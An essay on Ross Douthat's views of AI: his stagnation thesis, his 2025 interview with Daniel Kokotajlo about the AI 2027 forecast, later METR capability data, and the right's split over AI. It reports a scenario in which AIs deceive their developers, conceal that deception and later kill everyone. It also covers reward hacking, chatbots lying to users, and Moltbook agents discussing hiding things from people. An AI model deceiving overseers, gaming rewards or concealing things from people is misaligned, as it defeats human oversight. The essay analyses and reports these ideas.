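# Ross Douthat on whether AGI is near and on the American right's split over AI

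## Douthat's stagnation thesis and where AI fits in it

Ross Douthat, a conservative Catholic writer, has been an opinion columnist at The New York Times since 2009 and hosts its podcast "Interesting Times". Before he turned to artificial intelligence, he already had a theory that rich societies have been stuck for about fifty years. That theory helps explain why he declines to say whether artificial general intelligence is near.

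Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI better than the best humans at every intellectual task. People who write about AI usually treat the two as successive stages. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the standard story as a long era of narrow machines inferior to people, then a short era in which machines match human capability, then a mysterious era.

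### The argument of "The Decadent Society"

Douthat published *The Decadent Society: How We Became the Victims of Our Own Success* in February 2020. He defines decadence as "economic stagnation, institutional decay, and cultural and intellectual exhaustion" in a rich, technologically advanced society (quoted in Law & Liberty), not as luxury or vice. He took the word from the historian Jacques Barzun, who called it "a technical label" for a restless age that "sees no clear lines of advance" (reproduced in Claremont Review of Books' *Comfortably Numb*). A decadent society need not be close to collapse. In Washington Examiner's *Q&A with Ross Douthat*, he pointed out that the Roman and Ottoman empires stayed decadent for a very long time.

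He divides the condition into four parts, which he calls horsemen. Stagnation is the slowing of economic growth and invention. Sterility means birth rates too low to replace the population. Sclerosis is the inability of institutions, especially governments, to act or reform themselves. Repetition is a culture of sequels, remakes and recurring arguments. The four parts reinforce one another. For example, small families slow growth, which leaves less support for having children.

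Douthat argues that technological and economic progress has slowed since about 1970, with computing and the internet the main exception. He told the Washington Examiner that the United States now had to borrow heavily to get 2% growth, whereas fifty years earlier it could grow 4% or 5% without deficits. Much of his evidence for technological stagnation concerns what people can see. He borrows the term "technological sublime" from the historians Perry Miller and David Nye for an engineering feat that fills a whole public with the awe it might feel before a cathedral or a mountain range. Americans felt this awe at the steamship, the railway and commercial aviation. He says the last such moment was the 1969 moon landing, followed mostly by simulation, such as Las Vegas or films about space. "We used to travel faster, build bigger, live longer," he writes. He also argues that running water, a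 nineteenth-century achievement, still matters more to daily life than most recent inventions.

Peter Thiel, the technology investor whose writing on stagnation Douthat drew on, added an example from aviation in "Back to the Future", his review of the book for *First Things*. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at 977 kilometres per hour, while the 737 MAX, sixty years newer, cruises at 839.

Comparisons like these show that some kinds of progress stopped, but they are weaker evidence that progress in general did, since useful inventions are often unspectacular. The economist Nikolai Wenzel argued roughly this in a review for Econlib, citing online banking, cheap consumer goods and the software that let much of the population keep working through the pandemic as real gains, though less dramatic than a moon landing. John Sexton was more sympathetic in *Go West, Old Man*, published in The New Atlantis,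 but observed that one would need to know a lot about many fields to judge whether innovation has slowed across the board. He also noted that Douthat sets the internet aside partly on the philosophical ground that life online is not fully real.

Reviewers disagree about what Douthat thinks caused the slowdown. Sexton says he believes people have already made the easy discoveries and many of the hard ones. Thiel praises him for rejecting that excuse. The cause affects how much AI could help. If the remaining discoveries are simply hard, a stagnant society needs more intelligence. If the trouble lies in regulation, risk aversion and ageing populations, even a brilliant machine will face the same obstacles people do.

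Douthat writes that decadence could end in catastrophe (an economic crash, or a climate disaster combined with mass migration) or in renaissance. He thinks a real renaissance would have several sources at once, including religious revival, new technology and a return to space, and he closes with the line "So down on your knees — and start working on that warp drive." He did not expect any of this soon. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ross Douthat on Decadence and Dynamism* (2020), recorded with the economist Tyler Cowen on the day the book came out, he said that if you project the United States' current course to 2050, "we stay decadent". He thought only a "disjunctive event" would change that, perhaps an invention already within reach or an unexpected revival of faith. He said he had mostly accepted Thiel's analysis of the technological and economic side. He and Cowen discussed space travel,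 gene editing and the alteration of human beings, but not AI.

### What the thesis implies for AI

Douthat himself briefly connects AI to his thesis in two ways in the book. He is sceptical that automation is transforming society, because "a society being fundamentally transformed by automation would have sharp productivity growth" and the statistics showed no such growth. He adds that "the harder limits on machine intelligence have not yet been overcome", and he doubts that anyone will ever have to face a true superintelligence. More hopefully, he lists an AI breakthrough among the events that together might end decadence, by setting off a new culture war that revives old religions or founds a new one.

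This suggests a broader argument, though Douthat doesn't spell it out in those passages. Someone who believes that half a century of promised transformations mostly disappointed has a reason to assign a low probability to the next one before looking at any details. But computing was always the exception to the slowdown, so the record of aeroplanes and space travel is weak evidence about software. Sexton similarly argues in The New Atlantis that, since Douthat concedes that computing still attracts enormous energy and devotion, whatever advances in AI are possible are also likely.

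Douthat told Cowen that he could imagine a "transhuman" revolution, in which technology remade human nature, and that it would truly end decadence, but he would not welcome it. He preferred space because people would go there as they are. Applying that distinction to AI is again an inference, though a small one.

By 2023 chatbots had made the question less remote. In a column published on 5 March that year, quoted in Livingston's *New Technologies, Old Attitudes* (2023), Douthat compared AI research to the fascination with UFOs and psychedelic drugs. He thought all three expressed a wish for some nonhuman mind to help with "leaps that we can't make on our own". A stagnant society might be expected to feel this way about AI. Douthat's 2020 essay on decadence, quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Are Developed Countries Decadent?*, had already described rich countries as waiting for "some saving innovation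 or revelation". Livingston was surprised that Douthat mentioned djinns and golems but not how badly bargains with them usually end.

### The owl nobody has seen

A few weeks later, Douthat took up the danger of AI in *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, which discusses *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that became a central text for people worried about AI. The column dates from the spring of 2023, since it describes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in large AI experiments as just signed, and Brin (2023) discussed that letter as current news on 13 April.

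Bostrom opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them, and only a few ask how to tame it. Douthat objects that sparrows know what an owl is, while nobody has met a superintelligence, so the people raising the alarm have to offer uncertain scenarios based on even more uncertain guesses about what such a mind could do. He grants that this does not make them wrong, and that the uncertainty might be a reason for more fear. But people generally restrain a technology after they have seen the harm. The nuclear test ban treaties came after Hiroshima, and he finds it hard to imagine persuading anyone to regulate TikTok in 1993.

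Douthat then narrows the question to whether a far greater intelligence would be much better at predicting the future. In an example from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, an average pundit early in the Syrian civil war might have given Bashar al-Assad a 40% chance of losing power within six months, while the best forecasters said less than 25%. That is an improvement, but not one a statesman could rely on. Douthat guesses that no machine will predict the month of a coup and name the conspirators, because there are "diminishing returns to any kind of intelligence as a tool of prophecy".

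This is a good argument about forecasting, but it doesn't apply far beyond that. Politics may be too complex for anyone to predict in detail, but mathematical proofs and computer code aren't complex in the same way. A machine could be very powerful, or very dangerous, even if it predicted coups no better than Tetlock's forecasters.

### Thiel's estimate

Douthat asked Thiel about stagnation in an interview that the Times published on 26 June 2025. Thiel was by then a leading figure of the tech right, the Silicon Valley investors and founders who had joined Donald Trump's coalition. According to the long extracts in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), Thiel still broadly believed the thesis, which he described as a claim about speed. He said progress accelerated from 1750 to 1970, then slowed in most fields but did not stop. Douthat suggested that if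 society was still stagnant, AI was the biggest exception, and a surprising one.

Thiel answered that AI is "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He put it at roughly the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, which he estimated added perhaps one percentage point to annual growth for ten or fifteen years. Compounded, that would make an economy 10% to 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain, but not an industrial revolution. He was not sure AI would end the stagnation, but he would still take it because "It's the only thing we have."

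He also gave a reason to doubt that more intelligence would be enough. He said that there have been plenty of smart people, that things have been stuck for other reasons, and that AI may not supply what is missing if it turns out to be clever in a conformist way. This argument applies the institutional explanation of the slowdown to AI.

The estimate is Thiel's, not Douthat's, although a hostile Commonweal essay on the interview says Douthat shares the underlying diagnosis "at least in broad outline". *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) disputes the diagnosis itself. It argues that small advances, recombined, often add up to large shifts, which people will miss if they look only for dramatic leaps. By February 2026, Douthat was treating an impact on the scale of the internet's as just one of several possibilities for AI, in a column that compared AI to the Americas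 as Europeans understood them around 1500.

### A worry that does not need AGI

AI might break the stagnation, but Douthat also thinks it can make decadence worse, even without becoming much more capable than it is now. He made this case in a spring 2025 Times essay, *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive*, which describes digital life as a "bottleneck", the term evolutionary biologists use for a period of intense pressure that only some lineages survive. The lineages he has in mind are languages, churches, art forms, small nations and families.

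The process begins when dating apps replace meeting people in person and short posts replace books. The substitutes are often worse, but they are easier and more addictive, so people keep returning to them and lose the habits that the older activities required. Eventually ordinary local life seems obsolete beside whatever is on the phone. People marry less, have fewer children and stop passing things on.

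He writes that all of this was the trajectory "before artificial intelligence entered the picture". AI strengthens each step by supplying artificial girlfriends and boyfriends and endless generated entertainment, and by sharpening the sense that human beings are superfluous. In Reason's *Ross Douthat* (2025), an interview recorded that April, he said that AI need not abolish work to have this effect. It only has to be good at producing addictive videos and companions that stand in for friends, which he said it already was. His remedy is deliberate effort, so the essay ends by telling readers to have the child and found the school.

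The causal link is looser than Douthat's prose suggests. Birth rates and trust in institutions were falling long before the smartphone, and in the same interview he called technology an accelerant of older tendencies, not their only cause. Still, his argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving, because it concerns products already on sale. It also implies that AI can improve while decadence deepens. A year later, Neve (2026) applied Douthat's 2020 book to AI in a similar way in *The dangers of AI in a decadent society* and, drawing on an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, warned that AI might make decadence permanent.

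### The thesis against the evidence of 2026

In 2026, AI has settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but American output per hour has kept growing at an ordinary pace, without the sharp rise that Douthat said a transformation by automation would bring.

AI can make progress in mathematics without much effect on productivity, because productivity is an average over an entire economy and mathematics is a tiny part of it. If AI doubled output per hour in work that accounts for 1% of production, the total would rise by about 1%. A proof also has no price, and adds nothing to measured output until somebody uses it to make something, which may take years or never happen. Firms need time to reorganise around even a plainly good tool. Better reasoning may not help at all where the obstacle is a permit, a clinical trial or a shortage of electricians.

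The mathematical results count heavily against the sentence in Douthat's 2020 book about the harder limits on machine intelligence, because some of those limits have gone. They also weaken the idea that the great remaining problems are beyond reach, at least in a field where thought alone can solve them. They count much less against the claim about the physical world, where Douthat and Thiel have always said the stagnation lies.

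Douthat's own test was whether automation had transformed the American economy, and ordinary productivity growth supports his view that it has not yet done so. But productivity statistics describe the past, and they would look much the same now whether AI's impact eventually levels off at the size of the internet's or grows far larger.

A stagnationist could classify the proofs as progress in computing, which the thesis already treats as an exception. But if every new AI result were classified that way, nothing AI achieved could count against the thesis. The productivity test avoids this problem because it specifies in advance an outcome that would show Douthat to be wrong.

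## Questioning the forecasters: the AI 2027 interview and the New World column

Douthat's earlier doubts about AI were fairly general, but in May 2025 he raised more specific ones with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose group had just published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within about three years.

Kokotajlo's record gave people some reason to listen to him. Years earlier he had written a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice the post's date might take it for a garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote the new scenario, so this praise is not independent. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he founded a forecasting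 group, the AI Futures Project.

### The forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future in detail. As Kokotajlo explained to Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that future begins with AI agents that work like remote employees. Someone gives them a task, and they browse the web, write and run code, and return the result. By early 2027 they are good enough to replace software engineers. Automated coding speeds up AI research, and then AIs take over the rest of the research, so that each generation designs the next. The step from systems much like those of 2025 to superintelligence takes a year or less.

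Meanwhile the United States and China each fear falling behind, so their governments let the AIs into factories and armies. Nobody can tell what goals the AIs have learned. Kokotajlo compared them to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve your problem but may care mostly about whatever determines their pay. In the third quarter of 2027, researchers at the leading American company find signs that their AIs are deceiving them. If the company chooses a quick fix, the AIs get better at hiding their deception, wait until they have enough physical power, and kill everyone. If it chooses a thorough fix, people stay in charge, though hardly anyone has a job and a few people may control all the AIs.

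The title is a little misleading. AI 2027 later added a note that 2027 was the forecasters' modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought an event was as likely as not to have happened, were later. By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's own guess was "more like 2028".

### Robot plumbers

Douthat said his main doubt was about the speed of physical change, not the ultimate scenario. He had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling to stock a refrigerator. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligences would design the robots themselves and would learn more from each experiment than human engineers do. Douthat, who has written about zoning, pointed out that someone still has to find land for a factory and arrange its supply chains, and that people would still control both.

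Kokotajlo asked how much slower that would make things. Douthat said he wasn't writing a forecast, but would bet on five to ten years from when a "supermind" works out the best way to build a robot plumber to when many factories are producing them.

Under Douthat's bet, a design that exists in 2028 would reach mass production between 2033 and 2038, and one that exists only in 2040 would reach it between 2045 and 2050. He was betting on how long deployment would take once a superintelligence exists, so the bet gives no date for AGI.

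Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected things to go much faster. He imagined superintelligences telling the president that they could transform the economy in one year without regulations or ten years with them, while China pressed ahead. The government would then create special economic zones with no red tape. He noted that the United States took a couple of years to convert car factories to bomber production in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligences might convert car factories to robot production in six months.

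The wartime example shows that political will can remove many obstacles. But those factories made a kind of machine people already knew how to build, for a single customer in a war. A robot that can work in anybody's bathroom is harder to produce, and Douthat's range seems at least as plausible as Kokotajlo's six months.

Kokotajlo's better reply was that the difference may not matter much. If the AIs are deceiving the White House and the companies, and everyone thinks things are going well, a five-year rollout only means "five years to turn the situation around instead of one". He granted that this would be better. Five years do offer more chances to catch a lie, though the delay helps only if somebody uses it. The dangerous part of his story also happens before there are any robot plumbers, when AIs take over AI research inside a company, where zoning boards have little influence.

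### What intelligence can do

Douthat also asked whether AI might run into limits of its own. The Times had reported that newer models were better at mathematics but made more things up, and he suggested that trade-offs like this might limit progress. Kokotajlo agreed that progress would not be smooth. He distinguished ordinary mistakes, which he thought made up most hallucinations, from lies, where there is evidence that the AI knew better. He also discussed reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. He was glad this problem had shown up early, because companies still had a couple of years to fix it.

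That is a good answer about honesty, but it leaves open whether unreliability will hold AI back. Events since then suggest that this depends on the work. The AI proofs of 2026 show that errors need not stop progress where a computer can check each step and throw out the failures, but most jobs have no such checker.

Douthat next questioned whether customers would choose AI over people. A robot plumber might never be much better than a human one, in which case people might prefer the person. He admitted that the best AI models might already beat a human research assistant in some respects, but said he would keep hiring a person because "I'm a stubborn human being". He thought this preference would slow AI down a lot unless AI is "immediately 200 percent better". Kokotajlo replied that this was hard to predict, but that his group still expected things to go about as fast as in the scenario.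 Douthat is probably right about plumbers and perhaps about columnists, but an AI company racing its competitors has little reason to prefer humans in its own laboratory.

Douthat's most general objection was that the scenario assumes a sufficiently capable intelligence can do almost anything. He said an AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola is impressive, but that wouldn't give it control of a democracy. This extends his 2023 argument about the limits of forecasting. Kokotajlo completely agreed that one has to ask how much real power each skill would bring, and said his group had done so. So their disagreement was mainly about particular cases, such as how fast a factory can change its product.

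They also discussed consciousness. Douthat suspected that a mind has to be able to stand outside its own processing to notice its mistakes, and that a conscious AI would be likelier to form its own idea of its destiny and turn on humanity. Kokotajlo answered that if consciousness has effects like these, training will produce it, because nobody can be very good at difficult tasks without reflecting on how they might be wrong. He left the separate question of whether the AI would really experience anything to philosophy. Douthat noted that this answer relies on an unproven theory in which consciousness simply emerges. That's true, but the forecast depends only on AIs checking their own work and pursuing goals, whether or not they experience anything.

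Douthat repeated a point he had made in 2023, that political systems don't regulate against harms people haven't yet suffered. He drew the uncomfortable conclusion that people who want limits on AI might have reason to root for an accident in which an AI's mistake kills many people. Kokotajlo would not hope for that, but he agreed about politics and said this was why the situation was so frightening, since by the time anyone has experienced a superintelligence seizing power, it is too late to regulate. He put some hope in smaller warnings, such as chatbots that lie to users, which are too trivial to move a government but let scientists study the problem.

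### The Americas in 1500

In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, a Times column that a regional newspaper reprinted on 4 February, Douthat (2026) explained why he found such forecasts so hard to judge. He had been reading a history of the conquistadors and thinking about the years when Europeans knew that Columbus had found something but not what it was. People at home depended on reports from adventurers, who had every incentive to exaggerate because they needed money for the next voyage.

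Douthat thought he was in much the same position. He doesn't code, has no technical background and lives far from San Francisco, so he relies on what other people tell him, and they disagree. Some expect AI to matter about as much as the internet, as if Columbus had found islands like the Azores, only bigger. Others expect another Industrial Revolution, which corresponds to finding whole continents and to the rise and fall of empires. A third group expects people to merge with machines or be killed by them, and Douthat compares this group to Ponce de León looking for the Fountain of Youth.

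The middle group was right about the Americas. Douthat warned that we can't conclude anything about AI from this, and he declined to pick a group. But he called AI "real and strange" and said it was moving much faster than the exploration of the Americas had. He urged readers to pay more attention, though he admitted he couldn't tell them what decisions to make.

The analogy is right to suggest caution about testimony from people with an interest in the answer. Kokotajlo himself had told Douthat not to take AI executives at their word. But a witness with an interest can still be right, and the witnesses don't all have the same interest. Kokotajlo, for example, had left the company whose plans he was describing. The analogy also fails in one respect, because exaggeration could not make America larger, while excitement about AI raises money that companies spend on building more of it.

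Douthat refuses to choose among the three possibilities, but he could still have given rough odds for each, as Kokotajlo's group does, and changed them as evidence came in. Without odds, readers can't easily tell what would change his mind.

### deBoer's reply

The essayist Freddie deBoer thought the column was mostly wishful. He began *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* with the column's Times headline, "Pay More Attention to AI", and observed that the press had written about little else for three years. He argued that truly transformative technology is obvious. If indoor plumbing vanished tomorrow, nobody would need an essay explaining why it had mattered, so if AI still needs advocates, he reasoned, it hasn't transformed anything. He no longer wanted to hear what AI was going to do, only what it was doing now.

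DeBoer was especially unimpressed by Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents talk to one another, which Douthat had offered to sceptics as a sign that something strange was happening. The agents there invented religions and discussed hiding things from people. DeBoer replied that language models had been able to prompt each other for years, and that a model trained on human writing will naturally produce the kind of posts people expect from an AI forum.

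DeBoer was right about Moltbook. Underwood, in *social effects of machine learning*, points out that such agents depend on a human patron who pays for the computer, sets the policies and connects the account. A conversation about concealment on such a forum is poor evidence that the agents want to conceal anything. But deBoer also argued that these systems don't think and only match patterns and predict the next word. Even if that describes the mechanism fairly, it doesn't tell us what the systems can do, and by the end of 2026 they had done much more than his essay would lead readers to expect.

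Better evidence than Moltbook already existed. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks had risen from about five hours to about twelve between two models released two and a half months apart. The twelve-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, it described what AI could do at the time, which is what deBoer had asked for.

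He also thought Douthat's interest in AI came from a longing he saw in all of Douthat's work, from the memoir about Harvard to the books on illness and religion and the fantasy novel. There is some truth in this. Douthat had himself described the wish for a nonhuman mind to rescue a stuck society, and he told Kokotajlo that "the world that I want to believe in" was one where people master the technology and colonise other planets, a little like "Star Trek". But Kokotajlo was not predicting that world, and Douthat said his first reading of the forecast had given him two hours of dark thoughts. Even if Douthat does hope for powerful AI, it may still arrive.

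Douthat answered in *The left need sharper AI politics*, a Times column mainly about what progressives should want from AI. He conceded that a big change won't need "hype men" when it comes, but argued that people should think about it beforehand because it might come "as a flood rather than a slowly rising sea". This is a good answer to the plumbing test, which can show that a transformation has happened but not that one isn't coming. A reader made much the same point in a comment under deBoer's essay, noting that nobody in 1880 could see what cars would do. But anyone predicting an upheaval could give Douthat's answer, so it's a reason to prepare only if there is separate evidence that a sudden change is likely.

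Later in the same column, Douthat said AI had not yet drastically reshaped the economy, but that the chance it never would "diminishes with every new iteration of Claude and ChatGPT". He still gave no date for such a change.

### The forecast in late 2026

Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. In January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, his group's new forecast put superintelligence at 2034, and he said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It comes well before superintelligence, so the two sets of dates aren't directly comparable.

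A much larger change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

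Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive version, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

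Douthat's problem with witnesses also applies here, in a different form. METR is independent and saw Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have an independent opinion, which is better than a company's word, but they can't check most of the evidence behind it.

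METR's public tests are easier to examine. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more certain than the horizon estimates in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, an estimate of 27 hours could become anything from about 12 to 62 hours. Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026),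 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Still, the best models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year. Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, so performance on such tasks matters a great deal for Kokotajlo's chain.

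OpenAI's internal figures are lower than METR's. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers evidently find them worth using anyway, since Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put spending on coding agents at up to $23,000 a day. In the first *Research acceleration* post (2026), published in September, OpenAI said that it had an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while people still set the research priorities.

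So a model that can manage a 27-hour task half the time on METR's tests may fail half the time at an afternoon's work for an OpenAI researcher. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters should trust the results from real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's agents really handle, and that the AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of 111. Naam discusses some of the reasons to be cautious about these ratios. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, and some of the jobs that researchers give an agent may be impossible for anyone. But the gap is too large to ignore, and it supports Douthat's general suspicion that models that are capable on paper run into obstacles in practice, even inside a software company. It doesn't suggest that progress has stalled, since OpenAI's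 success rate doubled in seven months.

Well-informed people still disagree about how likely AI is to surpass human experts soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil how likely it was that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo said more than 50% and Erdil about 20%. They agreed that either probability was high enough to make a serious plan necessary. Douthat had made a similar point to his readers in February, without giving any numbers.

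Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. That would be a clear advance on the robots Douthat watched at the refrigerator, but still a long way from plumbing. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, as Kokotajlo predicts, Douthat's bet would mean that robot plumbers are mass-produced between 2032 and 2037.

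## Andreessen against Bannon: the split on the right

Four months before he met Kokotajlo, Douthat interviewed two of Donald Trump's supporters who wanted opposite things for Silicon Valley. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who made his name with the Netscape web browser, belongs to the tech right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the "War Room" show, belongs to the populist right, which distrusts large technology companies and fears AI's effect on workers, families and human nature.

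### What each man wanted

The Times published the Andreessen interview on 17 January 2025 as *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*. In the extract in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, Andreessen said Joe Biden's officials had tried to kill the cryptocurrency industry by cutting founders off from their banks and suing companies without defining the rules. He thought they were about to do the same to AI.

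Douthat objected that Biden's officials would say they wanted America to lead the world in AI while keeping dangerous technology from its enemies. Andreessen laughed and said that would have been great compared with what he got. He said senior White House staff told him and his business partner in May 2024 that the government would confine AI to two or three large companies under its direct control, and that there would be no start-ups. He said he asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, which people can download and run, when it is only mathematics and code. The staff answered, by his account, that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

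This is only Andreessen's memory of a private meeting, and he invests in the start-ups that such a policy would have wiped out. But it makes clear that he looked to Trump for freedom to build, and above all for freedom from AI regulation.

Douthat interviewed Bannon about two weeks later and then wrote a newsletter comparing the two men. An Indian newspaper reprinted it as *Does Humanity Have a Future in the Virtual and AI Age?*, and The Japan Times reprinted its opening on 19 February. According to Douthat, Bannon objects that an unregulated Silicon Valley means more of the globalism Trump ran against in 2016, and that it leads to a "post-human future" in which a rich elite tries to merge with machines and ordinary people become obsolete.

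The first objection would exist without AI. That winter it took the form of a fight over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad. Bannon thought the visas were unfair to workers born in the United States. Inskeep (2025) recounts in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* that Elon Musk promised to "go to war" for the visas and Bannon called Musk "evil". The second objection is much larger, and it depends on what AI will be able to do.

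### Why Douthat thought tech was winning

Bannon told Inskeep that the billionaires at Trump's inauguration were there because Trump "broke them". Douthat used a similar image, of defeated generals in a Roman triumph, but doubted that it described the real relationship. Trump seemed eager to work with all of them and to bet more and more on the AI race. Douthat wrote that the populists were getting their way on various issues but not on anything that would rein in Silicon Valley.

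Douthat inferred from his guests' behaviour that Andreessen felt more secure than Bannon. Andreessen declined every invitation to criticise other factions on the right, while Bannon arrived eager to fight the tech "oligarchs" and their "technofeudalism".

Manners are weak evidence, especially since picking fights is part of Bannon's job. Trump's decisions are better evidence, and he had sided with Musk on visas. Woolf notes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the fee for a visa later rose to $100,000, which gave the populists something but did not satisfy them.

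Douthat thought the balance between the factions would depend above all on "just how far and fast AI can go", but he didn't say how far that was. He wrote that many people who build AI expect a godlike superintelligence and some kind of marriage between human and machine. Bannon's warnings may sound paranoid, he argued, but they are close to what some very intelligent people confidently expect. Douthat suspected that these people misunderstand consciousness and may be wrong, but he was almost certain that AI would have some large effect within four years.

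Douthat doesn't explain in the newsletter why the politics should depend so heavily on the technology, but the reason is fairly clear. If AI ends up about as important as the internet, Andreessen and Bannon differ over regulation, immigration and monopoly, and political coalitions can live with such differences for decades. A compromise is much harder to imagine if AI can do nearly everything people do, because Andreessen's allies are working towards the future Bannon wants to prevent. Since Douthat has no view on AGI, he can't say how deep the split goes.

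### Tech with trad

He still hoped for a synthesis, which he called "tech with trad", and based it on two premises. The first, which he developed that spring in his essay on the age of extinction, is that digital life makes ordinary human ways of living seem obsolete even without AGI. In the newsletter he added that mass unemployment might come later.

The second premise is that hiding from technology mostly doesn't work. The digital age also has the energy, including the hopes of reaching Mars, building a new supersonic jet and curing cancer. Douthat thought societies that try to protect an older way of life from it end up with "empty cradles and emptying provinces". His examples were social-democratic Europe, with its good food and short working weeks, the Christian nationalism of Hungary and Poland, and his own New England. He made an exception for the Amish, who do seal themselves off.

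So he looked for a route between extinction and stagnation. He called it the "Golden Path," after the path for humanity that morally complicated messiahs use psychic powers to find in Frank Herbert's "Dune" novels. People on this path would accept digital technology but tame and humanize it. They would keep Silicon Valley's ambition while steering it away from post-human goals, and rebuild old ways of life in forms tough enough to compete with machines.

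The second premise is the weaker one. Birth rates have fallen in Hungary and Poland, but Douthat's own examples of the fertility crash include South Korea and Seattle, and neither has tried to keep technology out. If birth rates are falling whether or not a place tries to keep technology out, the decline is little evidence that trying was a mistake. The Amish exception is also awkward for the premise, because it suggests that strict enough separation works, at least for people willing to accept the sacrifices.

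The Golden Path is also very general. Douthat didn't say which laws, companies or churches would do the taming, or what would make Andreessen's side agree to it. He ended by promising to say more.

### Vance in the middle

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic populist who had once worked in venture capital, was the person in government best placed to combine the two sides. In March 2025 he told a conference sponsored by Andreessen's firm that he was "a proud member" of both camps. According to Walter Russell Mead, Vance added that people who thought the two were bound to clash were wrong.

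In Rome in May 2025, the day after Pope Leo XIV's inauguration, Douthat interviewed JD Vance and asked him about AI. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), Douthat asked how likely an economic revolution was while Trump and Vance were in office, and how much Vance worried that people would come to feel obsolete.

Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He said there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, doing somewhat different and more productive work. He expected something similar for truck drivers, who might sleep more and spend their time on the last miles of a delivery. Douthat pointed out that this assumed slower change than other people were predicting, and Vance agreed.

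The cash machine took over part of the bank teller's job and left the rest to a person. AGI could by definition do the rest too, so Vance's optimism about work amounts to a prediction that AI will stop short of AGI or take a long time to reach it.

Vance was much gloomier about everything else. He worried that young people had stopped dating, and that millions of teenagers would get used to chatbots designed to keep them talking and find real people, who have needs, less satisfying. He also thought cybersecurity might soon collapse, so that nobody could trust their bank account to be safe. He had read the AI 2027 scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

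Vance therefore accepted much of Douthat's first premise. But he said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and he hoped the Pope would. This leaves the humanizing half of the Golden Path to the Church, which can teach people how to live with chatbots but can't regulate the companies that make them.

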